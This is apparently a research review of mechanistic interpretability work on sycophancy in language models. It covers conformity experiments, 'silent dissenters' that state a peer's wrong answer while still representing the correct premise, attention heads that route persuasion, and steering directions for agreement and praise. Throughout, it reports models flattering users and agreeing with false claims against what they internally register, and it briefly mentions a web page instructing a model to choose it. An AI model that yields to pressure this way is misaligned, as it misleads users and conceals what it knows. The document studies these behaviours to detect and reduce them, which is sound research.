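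The "they believe" results also suggest that these models take expertise into account. Llama followed another person's wrong belief 11 percentage points more often when that person was an expert rather than a beginner, and Qwen showed a similar gap. But the models in this experiment barely adjusted for what users claimed about their own expertise. Later work has found stronger effects of claimed authority.

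Shapira and colleagues found partly similar results in four newer frontier models, which also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But a source presented as credible influenced them far more than the user did. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

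### Compliance and acceptance

When a model adopts a wrong answer, its internal answer may have changed too, or only its output. Social psychologists make the same distinction in people between public compliance, which is saying what the group says, and private acceptance, which is coming to believe it.

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) drew a related distinction between two reasons for conforming. Normative conformity is going along with others to gain approval or avoid conflict, and it can stop at public compliance. Informational conformity is taking others' opinions as evidence about the truth, and it may lead to private acceptance. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models.

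Psychologists can ask people again in private. Researchers can look for a model's private answer in its activations, but it is not obvious where to look. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, first tried to read a model's preferred multiple-choice letter at the point where it answers. To check this method, they had a coordinator tell the model to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer. The model's own letter, which the researchers knew differed from the reported one, ranked first in none of 1,000 cases.

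Their readout therefore missed a disagreement that was certainly there. Wang and colleagues found no strong preference for the right answer, but they used a similar readout, so their result does not show that the model had accepted the user's view.

### Reading a premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou instead studied a fact that a model needs for its answer but never states. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model has to get from the building to Spain (the "bridge") and from Spain to Madrid.

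The model first completes such a statement alone. Up to five scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, as in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments on people in the 1950s. They might answer "Rome", which correctly completes a similar statement about a building in Italy. The conversation names neither country. The model then completes the statement again, and the researchers look for the bridge in its activation just before it answers.

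The experiments used only facts that a model could complete both step by step and as a whole, which were about 3 to 9% of a collection of about 45,600. The model's first answer also had to be correct, which left 476 to 668 facts per model.

To read the bridge, they used the Jacobian lens. Where the logit lens computes W h, the Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation h by another matrix, J:

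logits = W J h

Both lenses include a normalisation step that the formula omits. Each entry of J measures how much a slight change in one number at the earlier layer changes one number in the final activation, on average over ordinary text. Multiplying h by J therefore estimates how the later layers would typically transform it. The logit lens is the special case that treats those layers as leaving h unchanged. Anthropic describes how its model Claude can use a concept read in this way for several tasks, such as recalling France's capital, currency or continent once "France" is active.

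Ni and Zou's readout score is the share of cases in which the bridge ranks among the lens's top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated control entity. They averaged it over layers that they had fixed before the test. A score of 1 would mean that the bridge was always in the top 100 and the control never was. The results below are for three peers and include only cases in which the model yielded:

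| Model | Yielded | Bridge score, Jacobian lens | Bridge score, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Three of the four models still represented the original bridge while stating the peers' answer, but the trace was negligible in Llama. Ni and Zou use the term "silent dissenter" for a model that yields but still represents its original bridge.

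The traces are mostly faint. When Ni and Zou required a place in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the score was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other models. Yielding also weakened the bridge. Compared with its value on the same facts when peers agreed, the score fell to 89% in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

The advantage of the Jacobian lens is less certain than it looks in the table. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers chose layers where that lens did better on separate development data. When they compared ranks directly, without the top-100 cutoff, the advantage disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed in Gemma. Both lenses still ranked the bridge above the control, so the finding that some of the bridge remains does not depend on the Jacobian lens.

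### Hiding the earlier answer

The bridge might have come from the model's first answer, which remained in the conversation. For example, an earlier "Madrid" could easily activate "Spain". Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test with the first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)".

| Model | Yielded, answer visible | Yielded, answer hidden | Bridge score, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.43 |
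| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.25 |

All four models, including Llama, now represented the bridge while yielding. They also represented it when they heard the peers before giving their first answer, with scores from 0.21 to 0.50. A model can therefore work out the bridge from the question alone while giving an answer that conflicts with it.

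Hiding the models' earlier answers also changed how often they yielded. Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 8% to 89%, so its apparent independence depended heavily on its earlier answer being visible. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B also yielded more often when its answer was hidden. Llama yielded less often, and Ni and Zou do not explain why.

### Why a represented premise is not yet a belief

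A question about the country where the Sagrada Familia stands already describes Spain, the bridge to the answer Madrid, so finding Spain in the activations may show only that the model has processed the question. It doesn't show that the model still believes the answer is Madrid. The yielding models also represented the bridge to the peers' answer, with scores of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 in Gemma and 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B. If representing a country meant believing the building is there, a model that represented both countries would believe the building is in both.

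Ni and Zou do not claim that the models inferred the peers' premise. Although capitals make a clear example, three of the four models never yielded on questions about them. Those models did yield on questions such as which country a university is in, where the bridge is a city. A country has many cities, so the peers' bridge may be active only because the model associates it with the peers' answer.

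A belief should also influence what a model says next. Ni and Zou tested this by adding the original bridge's direction to the activation of models that had yielded. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely continuation in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for the direction of an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, with uncertainty ranges that touched. The bridge had almost no effect in Gemma and none in Llama. Adding the direction of the original answer itself worked in 66 to 98% of cases across all four models, so the method could change their answers.

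The Qwen models could still get from the bridge to the right answer. Ni and Zou interpret this as compliance without acceptance, but the analysis was exploratory and they picked the strength of the push after seeing the results. Gemma's bridge may still be active even though the push failed there, because a push along one direction at one position could miss how the model uses the bridge.

A low readout score is also weak evidence that a model has accepted the wrong answer. The bridge scored 0.48 to 0.79 when the models answered alone. When a coordinator ordered them to state the wrong answer whatever they believed, it scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the others. The order gave the models no reason to change their minds, yet most of the trace disappeared. A model under orders may not work out its own answer. Asking a yielding model for the bridge after removing the peers would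 test its belief more directly.

Reading answers from activations mostly did not make group decisions more accurate, which suggests that yielding models do not reliably keep the right answer. Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate freely and compared the most common stated answer with the most common answer read from activations. After the first exchange, the stated answers were at least as accurate as those read from activations in every model, for example 76% against 71% in Qwen3.5-4B. Only Qwen3.6-27B's activations were more accurate than its stated answers in later rounds, when many copies switched to wrong answers that no peer had proposed.

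### Other signs that a model registers the error

Models can also go along with a falsehood that a question takes for granted, for example by asking where Michelangelo was living when he painted the Mona Lisa. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained largely on Italian and English, on 25 facts. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the facts when the question assumed it, but for only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth.

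Across all the versions, the Jacobian lens still ranked the true name in its top ten for 25 of 29 errors. In those 25 cases, Davide and Collovà removed the direction of the false name from the activations. This restored the correct answer in 11 cases and made the response worse in three. Removing a random direction or that of an unrelated word restored none. The removal may work partly by making the false name harder to write, but the correct answer was often the model's next choice.

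They also trained a probe that distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction restored none of the 25 answers. The comparison is somewhat biased against the probe, because they removed its direction in layers 19 to 29 and it was most accurate at layer 10. Still, this is another case in which information that a probe can read has no visible effect on what the model writes.

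Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reports broader evidence from twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Largely the same attention heads carried a similar internal signal when the models judged an isolated false statement and when a user asserted a wrong answer. In three of the models, probes trained to separate users' wrong opinions from correct ones also separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, but in the smallest model the AUROC was only 0.61.

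Pandey concludes that models register the user's error and agree anyway. But the signal comes from comparing prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is correct, whether or not the model yielded. Gemma-2-2B agreed with wrong users only 28% of the time, so it probably didn't yield on most of the prompts behind its average signal. The results show that these models generally detect a false claim under pressure, but they are weaker evidence that the models still detect it when they give in.

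Encoding the truth beforehand also seems to do little to stop a model from yielding. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) scored how strongly the activations of three models favoured the truth under a neutral prompt. That score barely predicted whether a model would later agree with a wrong user (AUROC 0.53 to 0.58).

Any remaining disagreement rarely appears in a model's written reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, found that the reasoning and the final answer nearly always yielded together. The average gap between their rates of yielding was 1.39% after a single prompt and 0.77% under repeated pressure. Reading the chain of thought would therefore reveal few of the silent dissenters that Ni and Zou describe.

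### Approval or information

Whether models conform to please others or to get the answer right seems to depend on the task. On factual questions, Shapira and colleagues found that hiding the answer from the user made little difference, which suggests that the models conformed to get the answer right (informational conformity). The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as expected if they treat claims as evidence.

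Bito and colleagues studied choices with no correct answer. They told each of six models that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display an apple or a banana, and that it privately preferred one of the fruits. Other participants then favoured the other fruit. Four of the models switched more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 responded mainly when the prompt added that the vote would affect its performance review. Llama-3.1-8B responded to neither the public ballot nor the performance review.

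Five of the six models also switched more often when the other participants had seen the room and noted its lighting. So the same model can respond to both social consequences and information. The two sets of results are compatible because Shapira and colleagues told their models that only factual correctness would count.

Bito and colleagues also searched Llama-3.1-70B for separate internal mechanisms behind the two kinds of conformity. They subtracted its activations for a secret ballot from those for a public one, and its activations for uninformed peers from those for informed ones. The two difference vectors pointed in different directions up to about layer 25 and became similar only in the last five layers. But each vector comes from changing a different sentence in the prompt, and changing any two unrelated sentences might also produce different directions in early layers. The study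 did not test this, so it does not establish that the mechanisms are separate.

Group labels can also affect how models answer factual questions. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. When the researchers assigned the model and its peers to arbitrary colour groups, the rate rose to 16.4% if the peers shared the model's group and fell to 4.2% if they did not. The labels carry no information about accuracy, so a model that weighed the peers only as evidence should have ignored the labels. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the no-label rate to 6.7% and removed most of the difference between same-group and other-group peers.

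## Attention heads that carry doubt and persuasion to the answer

Only attention heads move information between tokens, so researchers have tested models head by head to find which ones pass information from a user's objection to the model's answer. In several models, a few heads account for much of the yielding. Some of these heads also carry legitimate evidence, so a defence that targets them risks blocking that evidence too.

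### Heads that respond to doubt

Genadi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions, and let it answer in its own words. They then expressed doubt about each answer without giving a reason, as in the dinosaur example.

| | Second answer right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 31% | 21% |
| First answer wrong | 11% | 36% |

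The doubt lowered accuracy from about 52% to 43%. The model also corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers, although the doubt contained no facts about the question.

Genadi and colleagues trained probes to detect sycophantic replies. Probes on the MLPs reached up to 97.3% accuracy, around layer 10, and were almost as accurate as probes on the residual stream, which did best at layer 15. Accuracy varied far more across individual attention heads, and only probes on a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, were accurate.

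The researchers then steered each component away from its probe's sycophancy direction. For attention, they steered the heads with the most accurate probes. They compared the results with those from steering along random directions and from a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to stay truthful.

| Intervention | Flip rate, Gemma-3-4B | Flip rate, Llama-3.2-3B |
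|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Truthful system prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering attention heads worked best in both models. Steering the MLPs worked no better than steering them in a random direction, and steering the residual stream had little effect on Gemma. Steering several MLP layers at once also damaged the text, producing fragments such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

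The evidence that steering reduces flips is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The reported percentages match a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that steering cut Llama's flips from 44 of 85 right answers to 21 of 84. Gemma's fell only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, which could easily be due to chance. Results on other question sets were mixed. On MMLU, steering lowered Gemma's flip rate from 52.0% to 44.4% and Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%, but the truthful prompt alone lowered Llama's slightly further, to 58.3%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Llama's rate fell from 53.4% to 46.7% and Gemma's fell by less than one point.

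The steered models still corrected some of their wrong answers. The reported accuracies imply that steering raised Gemma's recovery rate from 24% to 39%, while Llama's fell from 25% to 22.5%. But the user never offered any evidence, so the experiment cannot show how the steered models would respond to a good argument.

Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 Gemma heads whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate, to see where the influential heads get their information. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology, while the others spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. An apology might therefore help cause the retraction that follows it, but the model can apologize without retracting its answer. In the dinosaur example, the steered model still told the user, "You are absolutely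 correct to question me!", and then gave the right answer.

Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but not whether that information affects the model's answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested for this effect by blocking attention to the user's challenge, and to a fixed reply that followed it, in one band of six layers. Retractions of correct answers fell from 37% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 1% in Gemma-2-2B. Blocking attention to the same text in randomly chosen bands had no effect.

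### Resisting doubt and knowing the truth

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy directions with "truthful" directions from earlier work, which steer a model towards accurate answers. Steering Gemma along the truthful directions made both its first and second answers more accurate but left its flip rate unchanged. The two kinds of direction had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and 32% of the top 32 heads were the same. Genadi and colleagues conclude that accuracy and resistance to doubt have related but largely separate mechanisms. However, the overlap in heads is well above chance, since two random sets of 32 from Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads would share about 12%.

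Pandey found a closer connection between sycophancy and lying. In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, the effects of patching each head on the two behaviours correlated at 0.49 to 0.93. The findings may differ because Pandey compared users who were wrong with users who were right, whereas Genadi and colleagues compared replies that gave in with replies that held firm. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, suggest that Pandey's heads therefore track whether a claim is true more than the user's opinion.

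### A head that selects the answer

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that argue for a specific wrong answer, unlike bare doubt, which names no alternative. It used 489 multiple-choice questions, each with nine passages that appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. In a neutral version, the user claimed to have no preferred answer. The system prompt told the models to put accuracy before agreement. Even so, on questions that a model answered correctly in the neutral version, the passages made it choose the promoted option at rates ranging from 30% for Gemma-3-12B to 55% for OLMo-2-7B.

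Sun and colleagues took cases in which a passage had persuaded the model and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the neutral version of the passage. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the output of head 24 in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 47.28 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next most influential head. Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-7B also had one dominant head each, and Qwen3-4B had two. The researchers call these decision heads. Llama's decision head also had the largest effect in a different task, in which a web page contained an instruction to choose it over other sources.

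A decision head's output is a list of thousands of numbers, but in Llama three directions captured 84.54% of its variation across prompts, and a fourth added only 1.88%. Along those three directions, the outputs formed four clusters, one for each option, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four equally distant points form this shape, so one would expect it from a head that marks four options as equally distinct.

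The output stayed at the correct option's corner when persuasion failed and jumped to the promoted option's corner when it succeeded, with few cases in between. The jump may look sharper than it is because the researchers excluded near-ties. Replacing only the part of the output in this three-dimensional space raised the probability of the correct option by 50.41 points, while replacing the rest had almost no effect.

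### Redirecting attention

Persuasion could change how strongly a head attends to each earlier token, what information it copies from those tokens, or both. Sun and colleagues found that each option's tokens already encode that option before the decision head acts. The head passes this information on almost unchanged, so its output depends mainly on which option it attends to.

They tested this by restoring only the attention weights from the neutral version, leaving the copied information as it was under persuasion. The table compares the resulting gain in the probability of the correct option, in percentage points, with the gain from restoring the head's whole output.

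| Model and decision head | Whole output | Attention weights only | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.28 | 42.10 | 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.72 | 56.87 | 87% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 36.42 | 27.05 | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B, head 29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, head 31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | 78% |

Redirected attention therefore explains most of the effect in every model. The smaller shares in OLMo and Qwen suggest that changes in the copied information also contribute to the effect in those models.

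### One number for each option

Sun and colleagues then looked for what controls the decision head's attention. A head scores each earlier token using the activation at the last token, q, and the activation at the earlier token, k:

score = q · (M k)

M is a large matrix that the model learned in training. The researchers replaced it with the simplest matrix that gives similar scores, known as a rank-one approximation. The formula then becomes

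score ≈ c × (u · q) × (v · k)

where c is a constant and u and v are directions. All the options share the same last token, so c × (u · q) is the same for each of them. Their ranking depends only on v · k, a single number for each option, which Sun and colleagues call the option-routing feature.

Suppose that c × (u · q) is 2, and that v · k is 1.5 for the correct option, 0.5 for the promoted one and 0 for the other two. The scores are then 3, 1, 0 and 0. The model turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Among the four options, the correct one gets 81% of the attention and the promoted one gets 11%. If a persuasive passage raises the promoted option's feature to 2, its score becomes 4 and its share rises to 71%, while the correct option's share falls to 26% even though its own feature has not changed.

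On new factual questions, the approximation's three highest-ranked tokens matched the head's actual top three 75 to 80% of the time. Sun and colleagues also changed the feature directly for one option at a time. After a shift of eight standard deviations, Llama chose that option in 56% of cases and Qwen in up to 90%, compared with the 25% expected if the shift had no effect. Shifts along random directions of the same kind had no effect. Llama still often chose another option despite the very large shift, so other information must also affect its choice.

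### From persuasive words to the routing feature

To find out where the feature comes from, Sun and colleagues removed the promoted answer's name from the passage but kept it in the list of options. For example, they changed "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" to "A person was a skilled navigator". They then copied attention outputs at the option tokens between the two versions. The largest effects came from several layers before the decision heads. Much of the effect disappeared when they held the decision heads' attention fixed, as expected if the earlier heads work by redirecting that attention.

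This part of the circuit is less complete. In Llama, copying the outputs of eight selected heads from the original version into the anonymised one reproduced 72% of the difference between the two versions, and copying in the other direction reproduced 46%. The figures were 12% and 63% in Gemma, and 32% and 26% in Qwen.

While processing the promoted option, these earlier heads gave about 40% of their attention to the passage. The promoted answer's name made up 5.5% of the passage but received 29% of that attention, and about half went to other words.

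The circuit depends only partly on matching names. When Sun and colleagues replaced the names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, Llama chose the promoted option 30.7% of the time, down from 42.5%, and Qwen chose it 21.0% of the time, down from 53.0%. The same decision heads still had the largest effects. Explicit names therefore account for much of the persuasion in Qwen, but a passage can redirect attention without them.

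### Objections that come after the options

Sun and colleagues placed the passage before the options, so the option tokens could receive information from it. In a conversation, a user usually objects after the model has answered. A token can only receive information from earlier tokens, so the objection can't reach the option tokens and must affect the model's next answer through other tokens.

Chen and colleagues found such a route in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared a plain question with one in which the user names a wrong answer. A third version contained no opinion but swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The swap also changes the letter the model gives, but only because the model correctly follows the new labels, so this version shows where ordinary answer selection happens.

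They then copied the last token's activation from the plain version into the others, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this restored the original answer only from layer 17 on when the letters were swapped, but began to have an effect around layer 12 when the user gave an opinion. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model selects an answer. The logit lens shows no preference at that stage, so the similar readout that Wang and colleagues used would have missed this early influence.

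Chen and colleagues traced the signal to a group of early heads, which they call opinion heads. Probes could decode the user's answer from these heads but mostly could not decode the correct answer. In Llama, disabling a few of them removed most of the yielding with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

Mostly the same heads mattered in other versions of the test. In each of three variants, eight of the ten most influential early heads from the original test were again in the top ten. In the first variant the model answered in free text, in the second the user named the wrong answer in a second turn, and in the third the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for instance calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

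With bare doubt, only four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the newly important heads encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. A probe alone cannot confirm this, but suppression would explain how a model can abandon an answer when the user offers no alternative. Other results suggest that the mechanisms are partly shared. Gupta and colleagues selected heads for their response to hints at a wrong option. Patching those heads also reversed 75% of retractions after a challenge in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B.

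### Conclusions and reasons

The strong attention to names suggests that models may respond more to a passage's conclusion than to its argument. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) reports this pattern in a case study of Qwen2.5-7B. In the final layer, each token of the stated conclusion received 0.63% of the attention on average, compared with 0.03% for each token of the explanation. When the researchers masked the words stating the conclusion but kept the reasoning, the passage no longer changed the model's answer.

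The per-token figures exaggerate the difference in attention because explanations are longer than conclusions. At these rates, a conclusion of 15 tokens would receive 9.45% of the attention and an explanation of 300 tokens would receive 9%. If the conclusion comes after the explanation, the conclusion's tokens may also contain information that earlier layers drew from the explanation. Masking the conclusion can hide which answer the passage supports, so the test does not show that the model did not use the argument. Zhao and colleagues caution that their analysis does not establish causes.

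Their behavioural experiments provide better evidence. One model tried to persuade another, and the researchers paired its message with the persuader's own reasoning, or with padding or a repeated conclusion of the same length.

| Added to the message | Rate of adopting the persuader's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
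| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless text was almost as persuasive as reasoning, and repetition was more persuasive than reasoning, although neither adds evidence. Content still had some effect. Adding another model's reasoning, which might contradict the message, made the message less persuasive than giving no reasoning.

### Evidence takes the same route

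Intervening on these heads could also stop a model from responding to good arguments. Sun and colleagues examined this with BBQ, a set of questions that come with either an ambiguous context or a fuller one that settles the answer. The right response to the ambiguous version is that the answer cannot be determined. They copied each head's output from the fuller version into the ambiguous one to see which heads carried the new evidence.

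The decision heads from the persuasion experiments were again among the most influential. Llama's head ranked first of 1,024 and produced the answer that the evidence supported in 44.6% of cases. Gemma's also ranked first, with 47.4%, and OLMo's ranked second, with 40.4%. Qwen's two heads ranked first and third but changed the answer in only 6.0% and 1.4% of cases. At least in Llama, Gemma and OLMo, the same heads contribute both to updating on good evidence and to yielding to pressure.

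Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem when they weakened attention to a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In Gemma-2-2B, cutting that attention to a tenth removed 75% of the yielding that wrong hints caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct hints added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85% and 60%.

A user's hint is only weak evidence, so some of that lost accuracy may have come from yielding to a user who happened to be right. The models also followed hints that weren't credible. Gemma-2-2B chose the suggested option 71% of the time when the user added, "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", compared with 14% without a hint.

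Gupta and colleagues found that these heads exist before a model learns to act as an assistant, so they may serve a more general purpose than pleasing users. Training a base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant replies with no such hints was enough to make it follow hints in chat format.

A selective defence would need to distinguish good reasons from bad ones before they affect the choice. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads act earlier than the decision heads, but a head that carries a user's wrong opinion probably carries a correct one too. Their accuracy test used questions with no opinion, so it would not have detected the loss of correct opinions. A defence could use information in the activations from which the decision heads compute their attention. Probes on these activations distinguished correct options from promoted ones with 81 to 90% accuracy on new questions,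 and Sun and colleagues used this finding to design a small correction to those heads.

### From multiple choice to conversation

Sun and colleagues' decision heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of each option. Most conversations contain no list of options, so the circuit cannot work there in exactly the same way. The strongest heads in Gupta and colleagues' tests on Llama and OLMo were in the same positions as these decision heads. In three other tests, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, eight heads reversed 69 to 92% of flips on multiple-choice questions across four kinds of misleading hint. The circuit played only a modest role when models answered in free text.

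The opinion heads seem to carry over better, given the eight-in-ten overlap on free-text questions. But Chen and colleagues measured only the model's preference between the first tokens of two possible answers. That measure would not show whether a full reply weighs both sides, hedges or changes direction. Genadi and colleagues scored complete replies, but they tested only bare doubt, which Chen and colleagues found to involve largely different heads.

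Reasoning before answering can also reduce yielding. In Gupta and colleagues' tests of Tulu-3-8B, it reduced yielding from 84% to 10% on arithmetic questions, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. A model can recalculate a sum, but further reasoning may not help it recall a fact. Experiments that take the answer from the next token do not measure this effect.

It is also unknown whether similar heads control yielding in much larger models. Gupta and colleagues' circuit analyses stop at 14 billion parameters, and Pandey found that patching every head in models of 32 billion or more was impractical on the available hardware.

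## Whether sycophancy is one internal direction or several

Chen and colleagues found that a user's doubt alone and a user's stated opinion influence a model through largely different attention heads, so the word "sycophancy" may cover several internal processes. If agreeing with a false claim and flattering the user have separate directions, a defence that steers the model along a single direction could remove one behaviour and leave the other intact.

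Two behaviours are separate inside a model if a researcher can detect each without the other and change each without the other. Changing only one of them is not enough to show this. If a weak push along some direction stops a model from flattering users but leaves its agreement with false claims unchanged, both behaviours might still depend on that direction, with agreement needing a stronger push. Neuropsychologists use the same standard, which they call double dissociation. They treat speaking and understanding speech as distinct abilities if some injuries impair only speaking and others impair only understanding. The standard can be applied to any pair of behaviours, including yielding to a user and yielding to another source.

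Two kinds of sycophancy can rely on the same components even when their directions are separate. In five models, Pandey found that the heads most important for agreement on contested opinions overlapped far more than expected by chance with those most important for agreement on factual errors. Yet the opinion direction was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual correctness (cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14). Disabling the shared heads could therefore affect both kinds of agreement, while removing one direction might affect only one.

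### Agreement and praise

An early sign that praise might have its own representation came in 2024, when Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from its Claude 3 Sonnet model. The researchers' list, quoted in Willison's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, includes features for sycophantic praise, empathy and sarcastic praise. According to UNU's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, setting the praise feature to five times its normal activation exaggerated the model's behaviour. To tell whether praise is separate from agreement, a researcher would also have to measure whether agreement changed.

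Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviors in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They defined sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement as repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise as flattering the user, whatever the answer. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5", it shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

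The questions came from arithmetic and eight sets of simple factual statements. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when no user had stated a view. For each behaviour, they computed the difference between the mean activation at the end of replies that showed it and the mean activation at the end of all other replies.

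In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Praise was detectable by layer 8. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

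The divergence does not require a dedicated representation of sycophantic agreement. Let A be a direction for agreeing with the user and T a direction for stating something true. If the examples contain equal numbers of true and false answers, and of agreeing and disagreeing ones, the two differences in means are proportional to

v(sycophantic agreement) = A − T

v(genuine agreement) = A + T

When A and T are at right angles, the cosine similarity of these two vectors is

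(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the answer is true, T would be close to zero and the similarity close to 1. As T grew to the length of A, the similarity would fall to 0. A similarity of 0.07 would require T to be about 93% as long as A. An agreement signal that appears in early layers, with a truth signal added in later ones, would therefore produce the observed pattern. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

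They next steered three models along each direction. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Direction | Change in the target behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
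| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

These figures probably overstate how separate the two kinds of agreement are. Because the models could answer the questions correctly, they almost never agreed with false claims and nearly always agreed with true ones before steering. Even a direction for agreement in general would therefore look selective. Adding it would increase agreement with false claims, while agreement with true claims could hardly rise. Subtracting it would reduce agreement with true claims, while agreement with false claims could hardly fall.

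A harder test, which left more room for change, used TruthfulQA questions that were not filtered for what the model knew. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a user's misinformation (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of replies and with a true claim (genuine agreement) in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it to 45.3% and barely changed genuine agreement, at 6.0%. Steering towards genuine agreement raised it to 9.1%, while sycophantic agreement rose only to 50.7%. This is better evidence that the two can change separately, but the effects were small even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment.

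Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested steering in conversations where a user kept up the pressure for several turns. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, compared with 0.02 of a turn for genuine agreement. The number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic-agreement direction and 0.10 with the genuine-agreement direction.

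The evidence for separating praise from agreement is stronger, because their directions differ from the early layers on and steering along either agreement direction barely changed praise. In Llama, however, steering praise changed another behaviour by 7.89 points on average, a larger effect than steering towards sycophantic agreement had on sycophantic agreement itself. The measure of praise was also narrow. Each model had to complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier scored whether the adjective was flattering, so the test does not measure how often a model would volunteer praise.

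Different sycophantic behaviours may have separate directions even though researchers have successfully steered "sycophancy" as a whole. If half of a researcher's sycophantic examples contain praise and half contain agreement with false claims, the difference in means combines both directions, so adding it shifts both behaviours. A mixed direction can also affect legitimate agreement. Buchan found that factual and sycophantic agreement occupied different subspaces, but that the steering direction lay about equally in both.

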